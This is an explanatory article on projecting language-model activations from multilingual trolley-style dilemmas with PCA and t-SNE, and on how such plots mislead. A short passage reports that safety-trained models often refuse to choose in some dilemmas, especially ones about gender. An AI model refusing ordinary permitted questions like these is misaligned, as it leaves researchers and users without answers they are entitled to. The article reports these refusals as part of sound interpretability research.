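# Plotting a language model's activations on moral dilemmas with PCA and t-SNE, and how such plots mislead

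## What a plot of model activations shows

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record. Researchers record them for hundreds of prompts, and each prompt becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then use a projection, which maps the points to two dimensions, and colour each point by something they know about its prompt. For moral dilemmas, the colour can show which option the model picked or which language the prompt was in.

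A hypothetical plot has 920 dots, one each for the English and Chinese versions of 460 dilemmas. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the model must choose which of two groups to spare. A dot is orange if the model spared the group mentioned first in the prompt and blue if it spared the other. The dots form two separate clusters. In both, orange dots lie mostly on the left and blue dots mostly on the right, with a mixed strip down the middle. Colouring the same dots by language shows that one cluster is entirely English and the other entirely Chinese.

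This picture suggests several conclusions that might be true but don't follow from it alone. The model may hold an internal representation of its choice, and the mixed strip may contain the hard cases. Because the gap between the languages is much wider than the gap between the choices, language may affect the model more than the moral content does. The model may even reason about morality differently in English and in Chinese.

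Published work also treats clusters in a plot as evidence about what lies behind them. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built illustrated dilemmas around five moral themes, such as care and authority. They had a model write captions for the pictures, then plotted the words of the captions rather than the dilemmas themselves. The words formed distinct clusters by theme, which the researchers say "confirms" that the pictures kept the intended moral distinctions.

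Models can judge moral dilemmas differently in different languages. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested 13 models on moral judgments in English and Chinese, varying the language of the dilemma separately from the language in which the model had to reason. Both affected the judgments, and the language of the reasoning accounted for roughly twice as much variance as the language of the dilemma. But two separate clusters in a plot coloured by language are weak evidence of such a difference in judgment. English and Chinese prompts share hardly any text, so their points could form separate clusters even if the model made the same choice in both languages every time.

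### The dilemmas

These dilemmas descend from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway train will kill five people on the main track unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, replaced the train with a self-driving car and used pairs of groups that differ in age, gender, fitness, social status, species or number. It collected about 40 million answers from people in more than 200 countries. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) turned the format into text for language models. Each side has one to five characters from a list of 18 types, among them a doctor, a criminal, a pregnant woman and a dog. One vignette has a boy on one side and an elderly man on the other, with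 gender and number equal. The researchers generated 460 vignettes in English, used Google Translate to cover 107 languages, and presented each pair of groups in both orders. Models with safety training often avoid a clear answer to such questions, so the prompt ends with "it should save", and the model usually continues with its choice.

The format is easy to plot. Each dilemma forces a choice between two groups, so every dot has one of two colours. Translation also pairs each English dot with a Chinese dot that has the same content.

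### From a prompt to a point

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A token position is a token's place in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer is a block of computation that updates the vector at every position. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position.

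The model's design determines the length of that vector. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) has the same number of layers and the same activation length. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists that length for several other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Bigger models mostly have longer activations (16,384 numbers in the largest Llama 3), and tiny models have shorter ones. About 4,000 numbers is a fair estimate for the models that a university group can comfortably run.

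One dilemma therefore produces many activations. For a 70-token prompt, a model with 32 layers computes 70 × 32 = 2,240 activations, or about nine million numbers. To plot one dot per prompt, the researcher picks one layer and one token position and ignores the other activations.

Researchers usually plot the activation at the last token. A model computes the activation at each token from that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had a model play a character with a good, neutral or bad past, who then had to decide, for example, how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. They recorded activations at the last token of the character's history, before the model had processed the decision, and again at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. A plot of the earlier activations could not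 show the choice between the options, because the model had not yet processed them.

With one activation per prompt, the geometry is ordinary except for its size. Two numbers fix a dot on paper and three fix a point in a room. In the same way, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The distance between two activations $x$ and $y$ is the straight-line distance from school geometry with more terms:

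$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2+(x_2-y_2)^2+\dots+(x_{4096}-y_{4096})^2}$$

Under this formula, many small differences can add up to the same distance as one large difference. Two activations that differ by 0.1 in each of their 4,096 coordinates are √(4096 × 0.01) = 6.4 apart. Two activations that differ by 6.4 in one coordinate and agree in the rest are also 6.4 apart.

A dilemma is much simpler than its activation. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small model only on Moral Machine scenarios. They described each scenario with 46 counts, one for each of 23 character types on each side. Their model used vectors of 64 numbers and matched 77% of people's answers. The 4,096 numbers in a general language model's activation can also encode things that have no bearing on who gets saved, such as the language, the wording, the order of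 the groups and the layout of the prompt. Any of these can affect how the points are arranged in the plot.

In the imagined plot, each of the 920 dots represents 4,096 numbers reduced to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most and places each dot by its position along the first two. The other common method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), identifies which points are close neighbours in the full space, then moves the dots until the neighbours on the page match those as closely as possible.

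### Classes and clusters

A class is a group of points that share a label, such as the orange dots or the English dots in the imagined plot. A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to each other than to the rest, whatever their labels. The islands are clusters in the plot, but the activations may or may not form clusters in the full space.

Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can have all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. This boundary is a straight line in a two-dimensional plot and a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions. A hyperplane is the set of points $x$ where $w \cdot x + b = 0$ for some fixed vector $w$ and number $b$. If it separates the classes, $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for one class and negative for the other.

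Classes can be linearly separable without forming clusters. An example is a grid of 400 dots in 20 rows and 20 columns, spaced one centimetre apart, with the ten left-hand columns coloured orange and the ten right-hand columns blue. A vertical line between columns 10 and 11 separates the colours without error, so the classes are linearly separable. But there is no gap at the line, because an orange dot next to it is one centimetre from its blue neighbour, the same distance as from its orange neighbours. Without the colours, nobody could tell where the boundary was.

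If we now cut the sheet between rows 10 and 11 and slide the upper half up 30 centimetres, two clusters appear, but each is half orange and half blue, so the colours don't explain them. If the upper block held the English prompts and the lower block the Chinese ones, colouring the points by language would explain the clusters. But the blocks might instead differ in some detail of the prompt's layout that nobody recorded, and then the researcher would have no label that explains them.

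The vertical line still divides orange from blue perfectly. The average orange dot and the average blue dot are 10 centimetres apart, while the averages of the two blocks are 40 centimetres apart. Both divisions are free of errors, so the larger distance does not make the blocks more separable than the colours. If one orange dot moves from the left edge into the middle of the blue columns, no straight line can divide the colours perfectly any more, even though the distance between their averages shrinks by less than a millimetre.

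In real data, labeled classes fairly often don't match the clusters. *Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) points out that one class can split into several clusters, several classes can share one cluster, and classes can be separable with no empty space between them. When labels come from outside the data, for instance from human annotators, there is no particular reason to expect the points to group by label. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a dataset with six classes whose points appear to form only three clusters. One cluster mixes three classes, another mixes two, and the third contains more or less a single class. Someone who expected six clusters in the plot might wrongly blame the projection, although the full space doesn't have six either.

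### Three questions

People look at a plot like the one with the two islands in order to answer at least three different questions.

Activations encode the model's choice, in the sense used here, if someone could tell from an activation alone which option the model picked, for new prompts as well as those in the plot. The simplest version of this is linear separability, which can be tested directly with a linear probe, a classifier that looks for a flat boundary between the two choices. Even if the probe succeeds, the activations may encode something else that coincides with the choice. For example, if the model always spares the larger group, colouring the dots by choice and colouring them by which group is larger give the same plot.

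*How far apart are the groups?* The answer depends on distances in the full space, and the graph paper shows why it can differ from the answer about encoding. The claim that language matters more than morality depends entirely on this question, because that claim compares two distances.

The two questions also call for different projections. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) concluded from earlier benchmarks and user studies that t-SNE suits finding clusters, while PCA is better for judging how separate the classes are and comparing distances between clusters. Even PCA can easily miss the direction that matters, because the plot shows only two directions out of 4,096. Of the 136 papers that Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed, more than half used t-SNE, often for tasks it does not suit, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method.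 *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found PCA far more common than t-SNE in biology, chemistry, physics and business research. But it also found researchers using the plots to confirm hypotheses in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations, which choosing a better method would not prevent.

A plot can show a difference between activations, but not whether the model uses it, because an activation can contain information that plays no part in the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, makes this point about probes, which on their own identify only what can be decoded from the activations. The trolley study *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) counts the neurons whose activity is about ethics, but leaves open whether those neurons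 are responsible for the model's verdicts, because only an intervention could settle that.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running and check whether the output changes too. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When one activation is replaced with the corresponding one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris". La Cava and Tagarelli did something similar for moral choices. They first checked for encoding, and found a direction in activation space that separated prompts about a character with a good past from prompts about a character with a neutral one, including prompts not used to find the direction. A plot could also have shown this separation. They then pushed the activations for neutral-past prompts forwards or backwards along the direction, and the model's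 choices shifted both ways, by more than when they changed the story itself.

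## Collecting the scenarios, the choices and the activations

Before running PCA or t-SNE, a researcher has to find or write the prompts, work out which option the model chose, pick one activation per prompt and decide whether to rescale the numbers. Any of these steps can create or hide clusters.

### Scenarios

MultiTP, the trolley dataset from Jin and colleagues, has 98,440 prompts, counting every language and both orders of the groups. Most vignettes test one of six preferences: humans over animals, more lives over fewer, women over men, young people over old, fit people over unfit, and high social status over low. The rest pair random characters.

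For each of 19 models, the researchers measured how often it spared the humans, the larger group, the women and so on. They then compared these six shares with the shares among people who had taken the Moral Machine survey:

$$\text{misalignment}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left(p_i^{\text{model}}-p_i^{\text{human}}\right)^2}$$

The score runs from 0, a perfect match, to √6, or about 2.45. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to people, at 0.55. GPT-4o Mini was furthest away, at 1.45, mainly because it tended to make the same choice every time in cases where people were divided. Every model's preferences varied with the language, but models were no further from human answers in languages with few speakers than in widely spoken ones. When the researchers grouped languages by a model's preferences in them, English and Chinese fell into the same group for Llama 3.1 70B but into different groups for GPT-4.

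These preferences limit what the colours in a plot can show. GPT-4o Mini always spared humans over animals, so if we coloured its human-or-animal dilemmas by who survived, every dot would have the same colour.

The English vignettes use only 61 different words in total, and two prompts may differ only in whether they contain "girl" or "boy". Such near-duplicates tend to have similar activations, so they can form tight groups in a plot regardless of what the model chooses. A plot with hundreds of dots may therefore represent far fewer independent cases.

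A shared template also has an advantage, because wording that never changes can't explain a difference between dots. That advantage is lost when the template changes with the label. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked models whether actions were acceptable, using one template that cited a rule and another that mentioned outcomes. A classifier that only counted words told the two kinds of question apart with 100% accuracy, but it did no better than guessing on newly phrased questions. If activations for the two templates form separate clusters, the templates' wording may be the only reason.

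One way around this is to match the texts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic, and removed duplicates.

Translations of a dilemma are matched scenarios too, but the match is imperfect. Jin and colleagues asked raters to score how much of the meaning survived translation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Simplified Chinese averaged 4.63 from five responses, and Polish got 2.26 from a single response. A model may answer a badly translated dilemma differently only because the translation changed the dilemma.

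### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

Translating a prompt usually changes the language the model answers in as well. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues took 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese dataset. Nine models judged each dilemma in English and in Chinese, with instructions to reason in English or Chinese, covering all four combinations.

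The researchers measured how often a model blamed the narrator. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning moved this share by 7.16 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the dilemma moved it by 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34, so the ratio was about two to one in both sets. Some models often didn't reason in English about a Chinese dilemma when instructed to. Among the models that followed this instruction more reliably, the ratio on the Chinese set fell to 1.62.

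The two-to-one ratio describes overall rates of blame, but counting flipped verdicts gives a different result. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the dilemma's language flipped about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, four of the nine models flipped clearly more often when the dilemma's language changed. The flips caused by the dilemma's language probably go in both directions and partly cancel out, while those caused by the reasoning language mostly go one way. The number of flips is more relevant to a plot, because each dot is coloured separately.

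### Choices

To colour a dot, we need to know what the model chose. The obvious method is to read the model's written answer. Jin and colleagues did this with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, so that the model always wrote its most probable next token. At higher temperatures the answer can change from one run to the next. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which each model answered each question 33 times, with the options in two orders. All 33 answers agreed in 82.7% of cases. The remaining 17% have no single correct colour, but one run would make them look as settled as the others.

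The other method is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers before it writes anything. If "A" has probability 0.48 and "B" has 0.32, we divide each by their sum and get 60% and 40%. We can then colour each point on a scale, so that close calls look different from confident choices. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, points out that the two methods give the same label at temperature zero as long as the answer is the first token.

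But the rescaled probabilities of "A" and "B" would also be 60% and 40% if the original ones were 0.00048 and 0.00032 and the model was about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case of this. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as an answer. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave those five numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion, because it was about to answer the quoted question instead. Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts computed from the rescaled probabilities were no better than chance at predicting who would answer correctly.

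They suggest checking the combined probability of the permitted answers first. They raised this probability by starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". In all nine models they tested this way, the permitted answers then had more than half of the probability on a typical question. The words "it should save" at the end of a MultiTP prompt serve the same purpose.

For models that reason before answering, the first token may give the wrong label even when the probabilities look fine, because it reflects the model's immediate answer, which may not be the one a user would see. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) read moral choices from first-token probabilities in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, and warn that models can reach different conclusions when they have room to elaborate.

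It also matters whether the colour represents the intended label or the model's own, because only the model's own is a choice label. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, 85 statements to classify as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The model agreed with the intended label on only 47 of them, and classified 58 as paradoxical. Colouring the dots by the intended labels would therefore produce quite a different picture from colouring them by the model's labels.

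**Refusals.** Models refuse to choose in some dilemmas. GPT-3 refused 12.1% of the dilemmas in Jin and colleagues' study, and newer models refused more. They usually answered questions about species or numbers and avoided those about gender. If we drop the refusals, we mostly drop one kind of dilemma, and the plot may lose a cluster. Giving refusals their own colour avoids this. Jin and colleagues also altered four models to make them refuse less, but a plot of an altered model's activations might differ from a plot of the original's.

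**Option order.** Models sometimes favour a position or a letter regardless of what it stands for. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the small model Phi-3-mini was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, and it answered "A" whether option A was heat, electrical, solar or light. Colouring the points by letter would make these four answers look the same. Colouring them by position can also make one moral choice look like two. If a model always spares the boy rather than the elderly man, it picks the first option in one order and the second in the other.

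The imagined plot with 920 dots has this weakness because its orange dots mark dilemmas where the model spared the group mentioned first. We can fix this by presenting each dilemma in both orders and colouring its dot by who survives. For all six preferences, the dot can be orange when the model spares the humans, the larger group, the women, the young, the fit or those of higher status, and blue when it spares the other side. If the model's choice changes with the order, the dot should be grey.

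Something like one dot in ten could be grey for a less stable model. Jin and colleagues found that, after a swap, models kept the same choice from 87.1% of the time (GPT-3) to 99.5% (GPT-4o Mini). Wasson and colleagues' result is compatible with this, though it looks much worse. They had five models compare seven kinds of moral violation in pairs, and tried to rank the violations from the answers. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Seven kinds make 21 pairs, and a single flipped pair can change a ranking. If each pair independently had a 91% chance of giving the same answer after the swap, all 21 would do so only 14% of the time (0.91²¹), which matches the 4 cases in 30 that didn't change.

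### Activations

Most researchers take the activation at the last token of the prompt or average the activations of all its tokens. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage to one vector, using linear probes to detect 17 properties of the text, such as an academic tone. The score was the probability that a probe ranked a random passage with the property above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The last token scored 0.764, and the best method, which combined tokens in a more elaborate way, scored 0.780. The gap was larger, 0.04 to 0.11, for properties of medium difficulty. The models were reading passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long, and weren't about to make a choice, so the result is weak evidence against using the last token for dilemmas.

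Averaging over tokens can obscure the differences between prompts built from a template. If six of a prompt's 60 tokens describe the characters, they make up only a tenth of the average, and much of the rest is the same in every prompt. Averaging may also produce a wider gap between English and Chinese than a last-token plot of the same prompts would show. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averages worked better than last tokens for steering a model between languages, and suggests that information about the language is spread over the whole text.

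Activations taken at the last token can differ between languages simply because the token differs. If every English prompt ends in "save" and every Chinese prompt ends in the Chinese equivalent, that difference alone puts some distance between the two languages' activations. Prompts in a chat format can avoid this by ending with the same formatting marker in every language.

Some studies use activations from after the model has started writing. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averages them over 128 tokens of the model's output. This would be a mistake for a plot of choices, because the output contains the answer. The colours might separate only because some activations come from the word "boy" and others from "man". Shi and Lee both stop at the last token of the prompt, before the model has given any answer.

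**Layers.** The same prompts can look very different from one layer to the next. Lee plotted four layers of Gemma with PCA. At layer 12, the two plotted directions together held 94.3% of the total variance. Their share was lower in the other three plots: 74.4% for layer 18, 59.5% for layer 0 and 52.4% for layer 33. Lee also trained probes to tell coherent statements from the rest. Their accuracy, averaged over the two classes, rose from 0.50 (chance) at layer 0 to 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. So the layer whose plot kept the most variance was not the layer where the probes best detected coherence.

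If a researcher compares plots from 32 layers and picks the one whose colours separate most clearly, that separation will sometimes be due to chance. Shi used a numerical score on prompts set aside for the purpose to choose the layer. Lee tested all 35 depths and corrected the significance test for the number tried. For a plot, it's easiest to fix the layer in advance or show several layers.

**Two recipes compared.** The studies by Shi and Reblitz-Richardson both look for moral distinctions in activations, but they collect the activations in very different ways:

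| | Shi | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained to follow instructions | OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, without that training |
| Texts | Moral scenarios with a question about acceptability | Moral sentences, each paired with a neutral one |
| Token position | Last token of the prompt | Average over all tokens |
| Layers | All 28 or 32 | All 16 |
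| Numbers per activation | 3,584 or 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Labels | Framing of the question; the benchmark's verdict | Moral theme of the sentence |

If one recipe gave clear clusters and the other did not, we couldn't tell which of these differences was responsible. Neither recipe labels the activations with the model's own choice. Shi measured the model's judgment by comparing the total probability of words like "acceptable" and "yes" with that of words like "unacceptable" and "no", but used it to test whether changing the activations changed the answer. Reblitz-Richardson's models only processed sentences and made no choices.

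**Numerical precision.** Lee ran Gemma in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds large values much more coarsely than small ones. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are less than 0.01 apart just above 1, but 32 apart between 4,096 and 8,192. Shi compressed the models' weights to 4 bits to fit them into memory. Activations at layer 10 of Qwen then had a length of about 430, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models. Shi attributes the difference to the compression, but did not repeat the experiments at full precision. If Shi is right, plotting activations from a compressed and an uncompressed copy of the same model together would produce two clusters unrelated to the prompts.

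### Centring, scaling and vector length

The activations now form a table with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate. Centring subtracts each column's average from every number in that column. This shifts every point by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same.

Scaling changes distances because it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the typical distance of its values from their average, so that all coordinates vary equally. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have 0.5. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the first coordinate contributes 10,000 and the others together 4,095 × 0.25, or about 1,024. The first coordinate then holds 91% of the total variance, and a PCA plot would show little else. After scaling, it holds 1/4,096 of the variance, like every other coordinate. But coordinates that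 barely vary, perhaps only because of rounding, now count as much as the rest.

A third option is to divide each row by its length, which is its distance from the origin. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) have lengths 5 and 10 and are 5 apart. After division both become (0.6, 0.8), because they point in the same direction.

In Lee's study, the first principal component at layer 12, which is the direction along which the data vary most, held 92.2% of the variance. Its correlation with the length of the activations was 0.99995, so the plot's horizontal axis almost exactly measured length, and it would have been a mistake to interpret left and right as a difference in meaning. When Lee gave every activation the same length, the first component's share fell to 26.1%. However, length can be related to the label, in which case equalising it removes real information. A simple check is to colour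 the dots by length and see whether the same pattern appears.

Reblitz-Richardson ran into a similar problem with noise. Noise of a fixed size disrupted the probes more in OLMoE than in OLMo-2, but a control for the scale of the activations showed that the difference was due to scale, so it isn't evidence that OLMoE encodes morality less robustly.

### Coordinates with extreme values

Some models do have coordinates with a standard deviation 200 times larger than the others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B never exceed 30 to 40. In models with such large values, one or two principal components can hold 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In models without them, it takes hundreds of components to reach the same share.

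These values, known as massive activations, often occur at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan measured their effect in ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. Leaving out the first token reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. A plot of last-token activations therefore probably avoids the problem in Llama but may not in Qwen.

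Averaging activations over all tokens, including the first, can separate two languages merely because their prompts differ in length. Suppose a coordinate is 400 at the first token and close to zero everywhere else. Its average is about 400/60, or 6.7, in a 60-token English prompt and about 400/80, or 5.0, in an 80-token Chinese translation. Leaving the first token out of the average removes this difference.

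Scaling the activations to equal length doesn't stop one very large coordinate from dominating. If one coordinate is 8,000 and another is 30, dividing by the length turns them into roughly 1 and 0.004. It's better to scale the columns first, or to remove the extreme coordinate and check whether the plot changes. If the coordinate has the same extreme value in every row, centring is enough, because the column becomes zero.

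### A matrix to project

For example, we could run 200 MultiTP scenarios in English and Chinese through Llama 3.1 8B and record the activation at the last token of each prompt, at layer 16 of 32. The humans, the larger group, the women, the young, the fit or the higher-status side come first in half of the scenarios and second in the other half. Each scenario keeps the same order in both languages. A second run with the groups swapped is only for checking the choices. Jin and colleagues measured 96.1% consistency for this model, so about 16 of the 400 dots would be grey.

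The result is a matrix $X$ with 400 rows and 4,096 columns. Rows 1 to 200 are the English prompts and rows 201 to 400 are the Chinese ones in the same order, so rows 7 and 207 hold the same scenario. The values are not scaled or adjusted for length. A separate list records each row's language and choice, but PCA and t-SNE don't use it to place the dots.

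## Projecting the activations with PCA

Karl Pearson described principal component analysis (PCA) in 1901, and Harold Hotelling described it in 1933. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the activations of a small neural network as it processed a sentence word by word (*Understanding AI from the Inside*). PCA is fast and produces the same result each time it is run on the same data.

### The algorithm

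The input is the matrix $X$ from the example above, with 400 activations of 4,096 numbers each. The steps are:

1. Centre the matrix. The result is $X_c$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of $X_c$, a standard factorisation into three matrices: $X_c = U S V^{\top}$.
3. Keep the first two columns of $V$, written $v_1$ and $v_2$.
4. For each row $x$ of $X_c$, compute the scores $x \cdot v_1$ and $x \cdot v_2$, and draw a dot at that position.

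The columns of $V$ are the principal components. Each is a direction of length 1 in the activation space, at right angles to all the others. The points vary most along $v_1$. Among the directions at right angles to $v_1$, they vary most along $v_2$, and so on. The matrix $S$ holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, whose squares are proportional to the variance along each component. The explained variance of component $k$ is its share of the total:

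$$\frac{s_k^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+\dots}$$

The four points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) are enough to check this by hand. Both coordinates already average zero. The first component is the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, along which the scores are 2.12, 2.12, −2.12 and −2.12. Their squares add up to 18. Along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, the scores are 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, and their squares add up to 2. The first component therefore explains 90% of the variance and the second 10%. If we keep only the first, (2, 1) and (1, 2) get the same score, although they are 1.41 apart.

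The sign of a component is arbitrary, so another program may draw the same plot mirrored, and left and right have no inherent meaning. When two components explain nearly equal shares of the variance, adding a few prompts can also rotate them into each other.

### What the projection guarantees

PCA is a linear map, which means that it only rotates the cloud of points and drops dimensions. It never bends or stretches anything. Suppose $d$ is the difference between two activations. Because the components are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

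$$\|d\|^2=(d\cdot v_1)^2+(d\cdot v_2)^2+(\text{the same for all other directions})$$

The plot shows only the first two principal components, so the distance between two dots is never greater than the distance between their activations, provided both axes are in the original units. For example, two dots 15 units apart in the plot represent activations at least 15 units apart, but the activations behind two overlapping dots may be close or very far apart.

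If a straight line separates the orange points from the blue ones in the plot, a hyperplane separates the same points in the full space. The classes may still be separable when the colours mix in the plot, because they may separate along a direction that the plot leaves out.

PCA finds the two-dimensional linear projection that preserves the most variance, but the directions with the most variance need not be the most important to the model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) points out that we can rescale a direction in a network without changing its behaviour, as long as the later layers compensate. If we multiply one coordinate by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10, the model gives exactly the same answers. But the variance of that coordinate becomes 100 times larger, and the PCA plot may look completely different.

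### A synthetic example with two languages

With artificial data we know what the activations encode, so we can check what the plot shows. Suppose there are 400 points in 4,096 dimensions, and each is

$$x = 10\,a\,e_1 + 1.7\,b\,e_2 + \text{noise}$$

Here $a$ is +1 for English and −1 for Chinese, and $b$ is +1 for an orange choice and −1 for a blue one. The directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each of the four combinations of language and choice has 100 points, so knowing the language doesn't help predict the choice.

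The data do encode the choice. Someone who knew $e_2$ could identify the right option from a new point's position along it about 96% of the time.

The total variance is about 4,199, of which about 4,096 comes from the noise, 100 from the language and 2.89 from the choice. PCA easily picks out the language, with a first component that points almost along $e_1$. The plot shows two clusters whose centres are about 21 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1.1 within each. This component explains just 2.7% of the variance, but that is more than ten times the average. The 400 centred points have at most 399 components with any variance, so an equal split would give each 0.25%.

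The plot greatly exaggerates the distance between the languages relative to the spread within each one. In the full space, two English points with the same choice are typically √(2 × 4,096) = 90.5 apart. An English point and a Chinese point with the same choice are typically √(2 × 4,096 + 20²) = 92.7 apart, only 2.4% further. The plot shows a wide gap between the islands because it omits nearly all of the noise.

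The second component explains about 0.4% of the variance and doesn't correspond to the model's choice. Orange and blue dots mix in both clusters. A researcher who saw this plot might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent its choice.

### The detection threshold

PCA misses the choice because it selects directions after seeing the data. Along any direction fixed in advance, the noise has a variance of about 1. But with 4,096 dimensions and only 400 points, there are always some directions along which the noise of many points happens to line up. Random matrix theory, which studies the singular values and similar properties of large random matrices, tells us how far this can go. For $d$ dimensions and $n$ points, the largest variance that PCA finds in pure noise is about

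$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2=(1+3.2)^2=17.6$$

The true variance along $e_2$ is only 1 + 2.89 = 3.89, so it can't compete on its own. A component can, however, combine a real signal with noise that happens to line up with it. If a signal adds variance $\theta$ along one direction and is strong enough to have its own component, PCA finds a variance there of

$$(1+\theta)\left(1+\frac{d/n}{\theta}\right)$$

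For the language, $\theta$ is 100 and the formula gives 111. At the detection threshold, $\theta = \sqrt{d/n} = 3.2$, it gives 4.2 × 4.2 = 17.6, the same as the largest noise component. A weaker signal has no component of its own, so PCA can't separate it from the noise. The choice adds 1.7² = 2.89, which is just below the threshold. Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché proved a version of this result in 2005.

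The threshold is exact only for infinitely large datasets. With 400 points and a signal this close to the threshold, one of the leading noise components may correlate slightly with the choice, but the colours would still overlap heavily.

More prompts lower the threshold. With 2,000 points from the same distribution, it falls to √(4,096/2,000) = 1.43, and the second component tracks the choice. A dot's position on the vertical axis would then correlate with its colour at about 0.75, even though that component explains less than 0.2% of the variance. Subtracting each language's average from its points would remove the islands, but it wouldn't help PCA find the choice among 400 points, because the threshold doesn't depend on the language. A linear probe, which uses the labels, does much better than chance on the same 400 points.

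### How real activations differ

The figure of 3.2 holds for a few signals in uniform noise, so it doesn't apply to real activations. Their variance is very unequal across directions, and much of what looks like noise in a plot of choices is other structure, such as topic or wording. A choice signal in directions with little other variance might get its own component with few prompts, but that component could be the fifteenth, which a plot of the first two wouldn't show.

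For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected 150 prompts with a moral dimension, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and asked 100 people to rate each one. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-4B and averaged the final-layer activations over all tokens. The first 42 principal components explained 64% of the variance, and the first 119 explained 95%. In pure noise with 150 points, the first 42 would explain a little over a third, so the variance in the activations is more concentrated than in noise, though far from two-dimensional. The figure of 119 is less informative than it looks, because 150 points have only 149 components.

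The researchers then tried to predict the human ratings from the components. The first 42 accounted for 33.9% of the variance in the ratings. A selection procedure kept 70 of the first 119, and these accounted for 39.1%. So components beyond the first 42 probably contain some information about harm, although with 70 predictors and only 150 prompts, part of the fit may be due to chance. For comparison, 42 features with readable names, such as "child harm", accounted for 27.3%.

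### Irrelevant features in the leading components

The synthetic example has only one distraction, the language. Real prompts can have many, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that they are easy to create. They tested whether methods that use no labels can find what a model knows. In one experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a set of film reviews. Each review appeared twice, once followed by the word "positive" and once by "negative". They centred and scaled the activations separately for each ending, subtracted the activations for one version of each review from those for the other, and ran PCA on the differences. They then split the reviews into two groups by whether their score on the first component was above zero.

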